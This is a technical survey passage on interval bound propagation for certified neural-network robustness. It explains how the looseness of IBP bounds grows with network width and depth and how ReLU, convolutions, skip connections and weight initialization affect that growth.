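Most classification tasks are not monotone. For example, suppose three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, are labelled negative, positive and negative. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* proves that no ReLU network can classify them so that IBP certifies every radius below 1, half the distance between neighbouring points. A network with one hidden layer can classify them correctly at all those radii, but IBP can't prove that it does.

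The proof uses the network's zeros at −1 and 1, where its output must change sign for the network to be correct at every radius below 1. The paper's central theorem shows that if a ReLU network has the same value at two inputs, IBP's interval for some range strictly between them contains that value. IBP therefore gives an interval containing zero for a range strictly inside (−1, 1), so certification around the middle point fails at some radius below 1. The same theorem rules out bounds for |x| that are exact on every box.

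The result depends on requiring certification at every radius up to the limit. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. So for any fixed radius below 1, there is a network that classifies the three points and that IBP can certify.

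Their construction has mixed signs but limits how much they widen the bounds. It cuts the function's range into thin horizontal slices, builds a small network for each slice and adds the results. Each network clips its output to the height of its slice, so its final interval can't be wider than the slice, however loose its internal bounds are. For a given box, most slices lie well above or well below the function's values there, and IBP bounds their networks exactly. Only four slices, two near each end of the function's range on that box, can contribute any error. As in the nested ramp, ReLU removes excess width after it has built up.

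This kind of clipping needs more than one hidden layer. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* shows that IBP can't certify a network with one hidden layer at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points that are spaced 2 apart and have alternating labels. At a radius of ½, for example, it fails for nine points, even though the intervals around neighbouring points are 1 unit apart.

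Baader, Mirman and Vechev prove that suitable networks exist, but they give no training method and leave open how large the networks must be. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* cites a proof by Wang and colleagues that converting an arbitrary network into one that IBP can analyse is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

The impossibility results also assume exact real arithmetic, while computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that, for any rounded function, some floating-point network has interval bounds that exactly match the function's range. The three-point proof doesn't carry over because a function on finitely many floating-point numbers can jump from negative to positive without being zero.

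## How does the excess grow with layer width and depth at random initialization?

Before training, a network's weights are random, usually independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The path products between an input and an output then also have random signs, so they mostly cancel when summed.

If 100 independent terms are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, their absolute values add up to 100, but their sum is on average only about 8 away from zero. For n such terms, the variances add up to n, so the sum has a standard deviation of √n and an average distance from zero of about 0.8√n. The layer-wise radius depends on the sum of absolute values and the optimal box radius on the signed sum, so the excess factor of a two-layer network with n hidden neurons should grow roughly as n/√n = √n.

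### Two Gaussian layers

Mao and colleagues make this exact in Lemma 3.7 for a two-layer linear network whose weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The hidden layer has d neurons, and the weights in the first and second layers have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. Each input reaches each output by d routes. The path product of route k is σ₁σ₂XₖYₖ, where Xₖ and Yₖ are independent standard normal variables.

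The layer-wise radius depends on the absolute values of these products. A standard Gaussian has an average absolute value of √(2/π), or about 0.798, so |XₖYₖ| averages 2/π. Over d routes, the average is

layer-wise: σ₁σ₂ · 2d/π

For the optimal radius, hold the numbers Yₖ fixed at first. The sum X₁Y₁ + … + X_dY_d is then a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, so it is Gaussian itself, with standard deviation √(Y₁² + … + Y_d²). Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times this standard deviation. Now let the Yₖ vary again. The square root is the length of a vector of d standard Gaussians, and its average is

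μ(d) = √2 Γ((d+1)/2) / Γ(d/2)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This average is slightly less than √d. The signed sum therefore has the average absolute value

optimal: σ₁σ₂ · √(2/π) μ(d)

Dividing the optimal average by the layer-wise one gives the lemma:

τ(d) = √π Γ((d+1)/2) / (d Γ(d/2)) ≈ √(π/(2d))

Each input contributes its radius times these same averages, so the ratio is the same for every input box and any number of inputs or outputs. The standard deviations cancel, so the weight variance doesn't affect the ratio either.

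| Hidden neurons d | τ(d) | √(π/(2d)) | Excess factor 1/τ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.785 | 0.886 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.589 | 0.627 | 1.70 |
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 8.00 |
| 500 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 17.9 |

With a single hidden neuron there is only one route, so nothing can cancel and τ(1) is 1. Mao and colleagues prove that the excess factor rises with every added neuron. They use d = 500 as an example because it is roughly the width of the second-to-last layer of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network popular in research on certified training.

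The row for 100 neurons can be compared with the coin tosses. In units of σ₁σ₂, the absolute path products add up to about 64 on average, and the signed sum is about 8 away from zero. So, on average, the products with the dominant sign add up to about 36 in absolute value and the others to about 28. IBP adds these two numbers, while the network subtracts one from the other.

In earlier work, Alsubaihi and colleagues found the same effect of width with a ReLU between the two layers. They replaced the ReLU with a fixed matrix that switches off the neurons whose upper bound is negative, which let them multiply the layers together before taking absolute values. They proved that, with Gaussian weights, the IBP interval becomes arbitrarily wide compared with the resulting interval, on average, as the number of hidden neurons grows. Mao and colleagues calculate that, for vanishingly small input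 boxes, the ReLU multiplies τ(d) by a factor that approaches √2 in wide layers, so the square-root law still holds.

### Other weight distributions

The square-root law requires only that the weights have random signs, but its constant depends on how much the weights vary in size. For weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is aσ, where a is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 for Gaussian weights, √3/2 ≈ 0.87 for weights uniform on an interval centered at zero, and 1 for weights that are all +σ or −σ.

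In wide layers, the signed sum of path products is approximately Gaussian for all three weight distributions, so its average absolute value is about √(2d/π) σ₁σ₂. The sum of the absolute values is a²d σ₁σ₂, so the excess factor of a two-layer network is about a²√(πd/2). For 500 hidden neurons, this is about 18 with Gaussian weights, 21 with uniform weights and 28 with random signs.

The difference between Gaussian and uniform weights matters in practice because, as Shi and colleagues note, the widely used Xavier initialization comes in both versions. For the same variance, Gaussian weights give tighter bounds because more of the variance comes from a few large weights.

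### From two layers to many

For a deep linear network with L layers, Mao and colleagues prove in Corollary 3.8 that

τ ≤ τ(d_min)^⌊L/2⌋

where d_min is the number of neurons in the narrowest hidden layer and ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down. Tightness therefore falls at least exponentially with depth.

The proof groups neighbouring layers into pairs and multiplies the two matrices in each pair before taking absolute values. This allows cancellation within a pair but not between pairs, so the resulting radius is at least the optimal one. Different pairs have independent weights, so their averages multiply, and each pair contributes a factor of τ(d) for the hidden layer inside it. The hidden layers between pairs contribute no factor, so the bound counts only about half of the hidden layers.

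Following a signal through one layer at a time counts all of them and gives the exact ratio of the average radii. This calculation uses the same facts about Gaussians as the lemma in Mao and colleagues' paper, but it does not appear there. Let the hidden layers have d₁, …, d_{L−1} neurons and let σₖ be the standard deviation of the weights in layer k.

1. Set one input to 1 and all the others to 0. The first hidden layer then contains d₁ independent Gaussian values, and the average length of this vector is σ₁μ(d₁).
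2. Suppose the vector in some hidden layer has length ℓ. Each neuron in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its entries with new Gaussian weights. The result is Gaussian with standard deviation σℓ, whatever direction the vector points in, and the neurons are independent of each other because they have separate weights. The average length is therefore multiplied by σμ(d), where d is the width of the new layer.
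3. For a single output, the average absolute value is √(2/π)σ_L times the average length of the vector in the last hidden layer.

The end-to-end weight from this input to this output therefore has an average absolute value of

√(2/π) · σ₁⋯σ_L · μ(d₁)⋯μ(d_{L−1})

For the layer-wise radius, there are d₁⋯d_{L−1} routes, and the absolute path product of each one averages (2/π)^(L/2) σ₁⋯σ_L. Since τ(d) equals μ(d) divided by √(2/π)d, the ratio of the two averages is

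τ = τ(d₁) τ(d₂) ⋯ τ(d_{L−1})

There is one factor for each hidden layer.

For a network with seven affine layers and 500 neurons in each of the six hidden layers, the corollary gives τ ≤ 0.056³ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, so the layer-wise box is on average at least about 5,700 times as wide as the optimal one. The exact ratio is 0.056⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁸, which means the layer-wise box is on average about 32 million times as wide.

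Merging the first six layers of this network into three pairs before applying IBP would make the average box narrower by the smaller factor, about 5,700. The box would still be about 5,700 times too wide, because the three hidden layers between the merged matrices would still lose their cancellation.

The coin-toss argument also explains the result for seven layers. About 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (500⁶) routes connect each input to each output. Many routes share weights, so their path products aren't independent. But any two routes differ in at least one weight, whose sign is random, so the product of their path products averages zero. The mean square of the sum is therefore the sum of the mean squares, as it is for independent terms, and the sum grows as the square root of the number of routes. That square root is 1.25 × 10⁸. The varying sizes of Gaussian weights multiply the excess by (2/π)³ ≈ 0.26,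 which brings it to 32 million.

A similar contrast between positive and mixed signs appears in statistical physics. Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, compare products of random matrices with directed polymers, a model that sums the weights of all paths through a random medium. The standard polymer model has only positive weights, so nothing cancels and the sum grows exponentially with the number of layers. They find that suitably scaled weights that average zero cancel enough to prevent exponential growth, provided that width grows in proportion to depth.

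### Width against depth

The product formula gives the following excess factors for linear networks whose hidden layers all have the same width.

| Affine layers | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 18 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 64 | 320 |
| 5 | 45 | 4,100 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 300 | 260,000 | 3.2 × 10⁷ |
| 10 | 5,200 | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |

Each additional layer down a column multiplies the excess by the same factor, about 0.8 times the square root of the width. Along each row, the excess grows as the width raised to half the number of hidden layers, so widening has a larger effect in deeper networks. Doubling the width of every hidden layer multiplies the excess by about 1.4 in a two-layer network and about 8 in a seven-layer network. Mao and colleagues describe these trends as exponential in depth and polynomial in width.

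For a fixed number of hidden neurons, the excess is far larger when they are arranged in more layers. A network with a single hidden layer of 600 neurons has an excess factor of about 20, while a network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons has a factor of about 260,000.

The excess grows exponentially with depth whenever the hidden layers have more than one neuron. Even with two neurons in each hidden layer, it grows by a factor of 4/π ≈ 1.27 per layer and reaches almost 100 in a network with 20 affine layers. A hidden layer with only one neuron adds nothing to the excess, but all information has to pass through that neuron.

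The order of the layers does not affect the exact ratio, so a narrow layer helps equally in any position, although the corollary's bound changes if that layer sets d_min. Hidden layers of 1,000 and 10 neurons give almost the same tightness as two layers of 100, about 0.015 and 0.016 respectively, because the product of the widths is the same.

### Random orthogonal layers

Gaussian layers, unlike orthogonal ones, change the lengths of vectors as well as their directions. Krukowski and colleagues isolate the effect of direction by studying uniformly random orthogonal layers, which they consider a natural initialization for deep networks.

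Each row of a random orthogonal n × n matrix is a unit vector pointing in a uniformly random direction. If all input radii are equal, each neuron's output radius is the input radius times R, the sum of the absolute values in its row. Lemma 2.1 of Krukowski and colleagues gives the average of R as √(2n/π) (about 0.8√n), with an error that shrinks as 1/√n.

Their Theorem 2.1 applies this layer by layer. After k layers, the layer-wise radius is approximately (√(2n/π))ᵏ times the input radius. The optimal radius is approximately √(2n/π) times the input radius for any k, because a product of random orthogonal matrices is itself a random orthogonal matrix. The result depends on the matrices being random, although the theorem's wording doesn't repeat this condition, because layers that only reorder the neurons are also orthogonal and don't widen a box.

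This is the same growth rate as for Gaussian layers, and the match is exact at every width. A row of n standard Gaussians has a random length and a random direction, which are independent of each other. The average sum of its absolute values, n√(2/π), is therefore its average length, μ(n), times the average of R. It follows that

average of R = n√(2/π) / μ(n) = 1/τ(n)

The exact formula for the average in Krukowski and colleagues' appendix simplifies to the same expression. For L independent random orthogonal layers, the average layer-wise radius is therefore (1/τ(n))ᴸ times the input radius and the average optimal radius is 1/τ(n) times the input radius, which makes the ratio of optimal to layer-wise τ(n)^(L−1). A Gaussian network with L − 1 hidden layers of width n has the same ratio. Row lengths affect both radii equally, so the excess in a Gaussian network comes entirely from the random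 directions of its rows.

In two dimensions, rotating by θ widens the box by a factor of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 4/π over all angles and so matches 1/τ(2). Ten random rotations in a row widen the box by a factor of about 11 on average, while the smallest axis-aligned box around the rotated square is never more than √2 times as wide as the original.

In wide layers, nearly every row has a sum close to the average. The variance of R, recalculated here, approaches 1 − 3/π ≈ 0.045. With 500 neurons, each layer multiplies the radii by 17.9 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

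Four random orthogonal layers with 64 neurons each widen the box by a factor of about 1,700 on average. The worst case is a factor of 4,096, which four scaled Hadamard matrices produce.

The function τ appears again in Theorem 3.10 of Mao and colleagues, where the two layers are not independent. The first layer projects a d-dimensional input onto a random k-dimensional subspace, and the second uses the same weights to map the result back to d dimensions. When d is very large, the layer-wise radius averages 2k/π times the input radius, and the optimal radius averages about √(2k/π) times the input radius. The exact ratio of the two limits is τ(k), the same value as for two independent Gaussian layers with k hidden neurons.

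### Averages and typical networks

Each of these ratios is one average divided by another. Mao and colleagues point out that such a ratio generally differs from the average tightness of individual networks, and neither number has to be close to the tightness of a typical network.

In the smallest case, with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, the ratio of the average radii is π/4 ≈ 0.785. Averaging the tightness of individual networks gives almost the same value, ½ + 4 ln 2/π² ≈ 0.781. But tightness is exactly 1 in the half of these networks where the two path products have the same sign, and it averages 0.56 in the other half.

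In wide layers, this kind of scatter mostly averages out. Depth introduces another kind, because the length of a signal after many layers is a product of random factors. Suppose a number starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. Its average across runs stays at 1. In a typical run, though, the two factors occur about equally often, and each pair multiplies the number by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After 20 steps, the typical value is 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06, and rare runs with many factors of 1.5 keep the average at 1.

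Cohen and Newman (1984), in *The Stability of Large Random Matrices and Their Products*, calculated the typical growth for Gaussian matrices. If all entries of the n × n matrices are independent standard Gaussians, the long-run growth factor per layer is, with probability one,

√(2e^(ψ(n/2)))

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of Γ. The average length grows by μ(n) per layer instead, which is always a little more. At width 2, the typical factor is 1.06 and the average one is 1.25. At width 10, they are 3.00 and 3.08, and at width 500 they differ by only 0.05%.

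These small differences add up over many layers. The typical length falls to half the average length after about 4 layers at width 2, 26 at width 10, 275 at width 100 and 1,400 at width 500. The number of layers needed is a little under three times the width, except in very narrow networks.

A fixed growth rate also exists for some non-Gaussian weights. *Asymptotic Lyapunov exponents for large random matrices* (2016) extends an earlier result for Gaussian matrices to more general independent entries with mean zero and variance one. A Lyapunov exponent is the logarithm of the long-run growth factor.

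For networks whose depth and width are both large, Hanin and Nica describe the whole distribution. They scale the weights so that the squared length of the signal averages 1 at every layer. For L Gaussian layers with widths n₁, …, n_L, the logarithm of the squared length is then approximately normal, with mean −β/2 and variance β, where

β = 2(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L)

With ReLU, the 2 becomes a 5, so the scatter is greater. Other symmetric weight distributions change β only by a small term that depends on the first layer.

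When all the widths are equal, β is twice the depth divided by the width, so the scatter depends on the ratio of depth to width. If the width goes to infinity at a fixed depth, β goes to zero and every network behaves like the average one. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the typical length moves further from the average. Hanin and Nica stress that the two limits therefore can't be exchanged.

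Their formula gives an estimate of box radii for a network with many inputs of equal radius and L − 1 hidden layers of width n. The typical optimal radius is about e^(−(L−1)/(4n)) times the average one, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of about √((L−1)/(2n)). Random variation in the layer-wise radius grows much more slowly with depth, because each hidden layer averages over n² absolute weights, which cannot cancel. Each layer's random factor has a relative variance of about 0.6/n², compared with about 0.5/n for the length of the signal. Almost all of the difference between average and typical tightness therefore comes from the optimal box.

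For the seven-layer example with width 500, the typical optimal radius is 0.3% below the average and individual networks vary by about 8%, so the figure of 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ describes nearly every network of this shape. With 100 hidden layers of width 100, the typical radius is 22% below the average, and individual networks commonly vary by a factor of two in either direction. Even this variation barely affects the result, because the excess factor of such a network is around 10⁹⁰. The ratio of averages is misleading only when a network is much deeper than it is wide, where it makes the bounds look tighter than they typically are.

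### Measurements on a convolutional network

Mao and colleagues tested these predictions on untrained CNN7 networks for CIFAR-10, varying the width and depth. They measured tightness both in networks with ReLU and in linear versions without it. For the ReLU networks, they used local tightness, the tightness for a vanishingly small input box around a given image. In both cases, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted.

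Mao and colleagues' poster plots the decline in tightness against depth and width. The tightness axis is marked from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁸ for networks with 3 to 13 layers, and from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² for widths between 2⁴ and 2¹⁰. These axis marks are not measured values, but they indicate that the tightness of an untrained CNN7 is in the same range as that of the seven-layer linear example.

The width plot also allows a rough comparison with the product formula. If all six hidden layers of a seven-layer network widen from 2⁴ to 2¹⁰, a factor of 64, the formula predicts that tightness falls by a factor of about 64³, or 260,000. The marks on the plot's tightness axis span a factor of a million, which is consistent with a decline of this size but can't confirm the exact power. The formula also assumes fully connected layers with independent weights, which a convolutional network doesn't have.

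For their experiments at initialization, Mao and colleagues set the starting weights with the method of Shi and colleagues, which keeps the layer-wise box at about the same width from layer to layer. Tightness in these networks therefore declined mainly because the optimal box shrank with each layer.

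## What do ReLU activations, convolutions and skip connections change?

The growth rates for random networks come from fully connected layers with no activations between them. Most practical networks put a ReLU after each hidden layer, many use convolutions, and some use skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. All three lower the excess, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

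### Local tightness

A ReLU neuron is on when its input is positive and off when it is negative. If no neuron's input is exactly zero at an image x, a small enough box around x leaves every neuron in the state it has at x. On that box the network is affine, and the two radius formulas for linear networks apply again with one change. Let D_k be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in hidden layer k that is on at x and a 0 for each neuron that is off. If all inputs have the same radius and ε is the vector of these radii, then

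optimal radius = |W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₁W₁| ε

layer-wise radius = |W_L| D_{L−1} |W_{L−1}| ⋯ D₁|W₁| ε

A ReLU neuron that is off outputs zero, which removes every route through it. Mao and colleagues define local tightness as the ratio of the rates at which the two radii grow as the box expands from a point. On a small enough box, this equals the ratio of the radii.

Adding a ReLU after the first layer of the small network from the earlier sections makes its local tightness depend on the input. The network computes y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 and y₂ = −x₁ + 3x₂, then z₁ = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). At the input (2, 1), y₁ is 4 and y₂ is 1, so both neurons are on. With radius ε for both inputs, z₁ has an optimal radius of 3ε and a layer-wise radius of 7ε, which gives a local tightness of 3/7. At (0, 3), y₁ is −2 and its neuron is off. Each input then affects z₁ only through y₂, so nothing can cancel and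 the local tightness is 1.

Turning a neuron off doesn't always increase tightness. If three routes have path products of 3, 1 and −1, the tightness is 3/5. Turning off a neuron that only the first route passes through lowers it to 0.

### The factor of √2

In a network with random weights, flipping the sign of every weight into a neuron flips the sign of its input, which switches it between on and off. Both sets of weights are equally likely, so each neuron is off with probability ½, whatever the absolute values of its weights.

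When ReLUs switch off half the hidden neurons, the layer-wise radius halves on average, because it is a sum of absolute path products and half the paths are gone. The optimal radius falls only by a factor of about √2, because it depends on a signed sum, which grows as the square root of the number of paths. Tightness therefore improves by a factor of about 2/√2 = √2. For a wide hidden layer of n neurons, the layer-wise radius is about √(n/π) times the optimal radius, compared with √(2n/π) times in a linear network.

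Mao and colleagues prove this in Corollary A.2 for two-layer networks with Gaussian weights and no biases. Their proof also gives the exact improvement at any width:

τ′(n)/τ(n) = 2 · (average of μ(K)) / μ(n)

Here τ′ is the tightness with ReLU and μ is, as before, the average length of a Gaussian vector. K is the number of neurons that are on, which has the same distribution as the number of heads in n coin tosses. The table lists values of the formula.

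| Hidden neurons n | Improvement τ′/τ | Excess factor, linear | Excess factor, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 2.59 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 8.00 | 5.68 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 17.9 | 12.6 |

The February 2024 version of Mao and colleagues' paper gave the factor as exactly √2, but the current revision proves it only as a limit for wide layers. The first row shows why it can't be exact. With a single hidden neuron, there is no cancellation between neurons for box bounds to lose, with or without ReLU. In layers of 100 neurons or more, the factor differs from √2 by less than half a percent.

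Mao and colleagues also estimated the factor by sampling random two-layer networks on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. They found 1.4167 ± 0.0059 for a fully connected network and 1.4228 ± 0.0368 for a convolutional one, compared with a predicted 1.4142. The corollary assumes that inputs are as likely to be x as −x, which isn't true of raw pixel values, but the proof works for any fixed nonzero input.

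The corollary covers one hidden layer. The argument extends to deeper networks, though the paper doesn't show this. Once the earlier layers are fixed, reversing the weights into a neuron still turns it on or off without changing any absolute value, so each hidden layer contributes its own factor τ′(n). For seven affine layers with 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the excess falls from about 32 million to about 4 million.

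### Boxes of any size

Shi and colleagues prove that, at initialization, ReLU halves the expected width of a layer's box, however large the box is.

Take a neuron whose interval before the ReLU has centre c and radius r. Reversing the weights into the neuron moves the centre to −c and leaves r unchanged, so the intervals [c − r, c + r] and [−c − r, −c + r] are equally likely. After the ReLU, their widths add up to

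ReLU(c + r) − ReLU(c − r) + ReLU(−c + r) − ReLU(−c − r)

ReLU halves the average width of an interval and its mirror image. If the interval is [c − r, c + r], its mirror image is [−c − r, −c + r], and both are 2r wide. After the ReLU, their widths add up to ReLU(c + r) − ReLU(c − r) + ReLU(r − c) − ReLU(−c − r). Because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t for any number t, the first and fourth terms combine to c + r, and the second and third combine to r − c. The total is 2r, so the average width is r. For example, [−1, 5] becomes [0, 5] and its mirror image [−5, 1] becomes [0, 1], so the average width falls from 6 to 3.

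The argument holds only if the centre is equally likely to be positive or negative. Zero biases satisfy this, as do random biases with a symmetric distribution. If every bias were positive, more neurons would be on and ReLU would remove less than half the width. The proof also doesn't cover batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each neuron's values.

An affine layer with fan-in n followed by a ReLU multiplies the expected box width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. Since this factor is the same for every box size, the average layer-wise radius of a random network without biases is exactly proportional to ε, even when many intervals straddle zero. The optimal radius may not be proportional to ε, because a larger box can turn neurons on or off, which changes the function's slope inside the box. The √2 improvement is therefore proved only for small boxes.

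### How small must the box be?

In the example at (2, 1), y₂ is 1 with radius 4ε, so both neurons stay on as long as ε is below ¼. At ε = ½, IBP gives y₂ the interval [−1, 3], which ReLU cuts to [0, 3]. Adding the interval [2.5, 5.5] for y₁ gives z₁ the interval [2.5, 8.5], with radius 3. The true range of z₁ is [3.5, 6.5], with radius 1.5. Tightness rises from its local value of 3/7 to ½ because the ReLU removes part of the layer-wise box.

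To find out how much this matters in trained networks, Mao and colleagues compared local tightness with true tightness, which they computed by mixed-integer programming. This method represents the state of each uncertain ReLU by a variable that is either 0 or 1 and finds the network's exact extremes. It is too slow for large networks, so they used a three-layer convolutional network, which they trained on MNIST at ε = 0.05, once with IBP and once against attacks. The mean relative error was below 0.5% for boxes up to the training size and reached 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

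On CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs, the error stayed below 0.3% for the network trained against attacks. For the network trained with IBP, local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high. The paper describes the largest box in this test, ε = 0.01, as bigger than the common benchmark size of 8/255. But 8/255 is about 0.031, so if 0.01 is right, the largest box is only about a third of that size.

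These results support using local tightness for small trained networks, but they provide little evidence about untrained ones. Shi and colleagues observe that almost all neurons in untrained networks are unstable, meaning that their IBP intervals contain both positive and negative values. An unstable neuron may still stay in one state throughout the input box, because its IBP interval may be far too wide. Even so, the condition behind the local formulas can fail at initialization for box sizes where it would hold after training.

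### Convolutions

IBP can bound a convolutional layer by convolving the radii with the absolute values of the kernel. The fan-in is the kernel area times the number of input channels, so it doesn't depend on the size of the image. A 3×3 kernel has a fan-in of 27 on a three-channel colour image and 1,152 on a layer with 128 channels.

The first fully connected layer after the convolutions often has the largest fan-in. In the seven-layer convolutional network that Shi and colleagues examine, this layer has a fan-in of 32,768, because it takes in 128 channels of 16×16 values. They calculate that under Kaiming initialization, which sets the weight variance to keep signal sizes stable in ReLU networks, a layer with fan-in n multiplies the expected box width by √(n/π). Averages over 100 random trials match this closely. The factor is 2.93 at a fan-in of 27, 19.15 at 1,152 and 102.13 at 32,768,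 so the fully connected layer widens the boxes about five times as much as a convolutional layer with a fan-in of 1,152.

Fan-in determines how fast the box grows, but it overstates how much cancellation the box bounds lose in a convolutional layer. In a fully connected network, every input reaches an output through every neuron of a hidden layer. With two 3×3 convolutions in a row, an output depends on a 5×5 patch of the input. The centre pixel reaches the output through all nine hidden positions, but each corner pixel reaches it through only one. The number of connecting positions for any pixel is the product of its horizontal and vertical counts, which each run 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 across the patch.

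If the hidden layer has 64 channels, there are between 64 and 576 routes from an input to the output. The routes between any one input and the output use different kernel weights, so the two-layer formula for Gaussian weights still applies, with the number of routes in place of the layer width. Summing the radii over the whole patch gives an excess factor of about 12 for the linear network, the same as for a fully connected hidden layer of about 230 neurons. A fully connected hidden layer of 576 neurons, which gives the next layer the same fan-in, has an excess factor of about 19.

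The √2 correction needs more care with convolutions because neurons in the same channel share weights and receive overlapping patches, so their states aren't independent. The layer-wise radius still halves on average, since negating a channel's kernel negates the pre-activations of all its neurons. Different channels remain independent, which suggests the improvement still approaches √2 when there are many channels. The sampled value of 1.4228 is consistent with this, though its uncertainty is six times that of the fully connected estimate.

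### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so a linear layer computes y = x + Wx. As a single map this is (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix. If the input has radii r, the smallest box around the outputs has radii |I + W|r. IBP bounds x and Wx separately and adds the results:

|I|r + |W|r = r + |W|r

Interval bound propagation (IBP) adds the whole incoming radius of a skip connection to the radius of the layer's output. It therefore multiplies the input radii by I + |W|, while the exact output radii use |I + W|. These matrices differ only on the diagonal, where a negative weight partly cancels the copied input. With a diagonal weight of −½, for example, an input contributes ½ of its radius to the corresponding output, but IBP adds 3/2 of it. In a wide random layer this overestimate is small, because only one of the n weights into each neuron lies on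 the diagonal.

The added radius accumulates with depth. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues consider weights scaled so that a layer without a skip connection keeps the expected box width constant. Each skip connection then sums two terms of equal expected width, which doubles the expected width of the box regardless of fan-in. Ten connections widen it by a factor of 1,024. Shi and colleagues suggest dividing the weights after each connection by 2, which removes the growth. Like any rescaling of a whole layer, this division doesn't change the tightness of a linear network.

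Relative to the true outputs, however, this doubling is much better than the result without skip connections. A rough calculation for linear networks with Gaussian weights (not from the paper) shows the difference. With the same scaling, a plain layer keeps the box the same size while the true signal shrinks by a factor of about √(2n/π). A skip connection preserves the signal by copying it. After k connections, the optimal radius is about 1 + √k times the input radius, where the 1 comes from the copied input and the √k from the k weight matrices, whose random entries partly cancel when added. Routes through two or more weight matrices add very little to the optimal radius, but IBP counts them in full.

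With 500 neurons per layer and six skip connections, the box becomes 64 times as wide and the optimal box becomes about 3.4 times as wide, so the excess factor is about 19. Six plain layers of the same width have an excess factor of about 1.8 million.

The advantage of skip connections depends on small weights. If the weights are large enough for Wx to be about as long as x, each layer with a skip multiplies the box radius by about 19 and the length of the true signal by √2. The excess then grows by a factor of about 13 per layer, compared with 18 in a plain linear network.

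## Can the scale of the initial weights stop the growth?

Smaller initial weights produce narrower initial boxes. In 2021, Shi and colleagues proposed choosing the spread of the random initial weights so that the average box width stays the same from layer to layer. This works, and later work on IBP training has widely adopted it. But smaller weights also shrink the network's actual outputs, so the boxes stay as loose as before relative to the values they enclose.

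### The difference gain

To measure the growth, Shi and colleagues define a layer's difference gain as the expected box width after that affine layer divided by the expected box width after the previous one. Between these two points, a ReLU halves the average width, and an affine layer with fan-in n multiplies it by n times the average absolute weight, E|W|:

difference gain = (n/2) · E|W|

A layer with a gain of 1 keeps the box at the same average width, while six layers with a gain of 10 each make it a million times as wide.

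Initializations designed for ordinary training make the standard deviation of the weights proportional to 1/√n, so their difference gain grows as √n. The table gives the gains Shi and colleagues measured in their seven-layer network.

| Initialization | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Xavier, Gaussian | 2.07 | 9.57 | 13.54 | 72.2 |
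| Kaiming, uniform | 3.20 | 14.70 | 20.77 | 110.85 |
| Kaiming, Gaussian | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| Orthogonal | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Shi and colleagues | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Kaiming initialization gives the weights a variance of 2/n, so the gain for uniform weights is (√6/4)√n, or about 0.61√n, which matches the measurements. The paper prints the formula as (√3/4)√n, which would give 10.39 at a fan-in of 576, where the measured gain is 14.70.

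The row labelled Xavier uniform follows ¼√n, which corresponds to a weight variance of 1/(3n). Xavier initialization normally uses a variance of 1/n when a layer has as many outputs as inputs, which would give uniform weights a gain of 0.43√n. Weights drawn uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n have the smaller variance. The PyTorch software library draws weights this way by default for linear and convolutional layers, and Shi and colleagues describe their baseline as PyTorch's default. The row has the lowest gains of the standard methods mainly because its weights are the smallest.

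### Setting the gain to one

For Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, E|W| is √(2/π)σ, so setting the difference gain to 1 gives

(n/2) · √(2/π) · σ = 1, so σ = √(2π)/n

Shi and colleagues call this IBP initialization. Its standard deviation falls as 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, so layers with a large fan-in n get much smaller weights. The standard deviation is √(π/n) times that of Gaussian Kaiming initialization, which is a ratio of 0.34 at a fan-in of 27, 0.074 at 576 and 0.0098 at 32,768.

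The first affine layer is an exception to the constant width because no ReLU comes before it to halve the box's width. The average width therefore doubles at that layer and stays constant afterwards.

### The signal shrinks with the box

Mao and colleagues object that no choice of σ can raise tightness at initialization, because smaller weights shrink the true output range along with the box.

The size of the ordinary signal, meaning the values neurons take on a single unperturbed input, shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the values entering a ReLU have a mean square of q and are equally likely to be positive or negative. The ReLU sets half of them to zero, which leaves a mean square of q/2. A neuron in the next layer adds n of these outputs, each multiplied by an independent weight of variance σ², so its mean square is nσ²q/2. Each layer therefore multiplies the typical size of the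 signal by σ√(n/2).

For Kaiming initialization this factor is 1, as its designers intended. For IBP initialization it is

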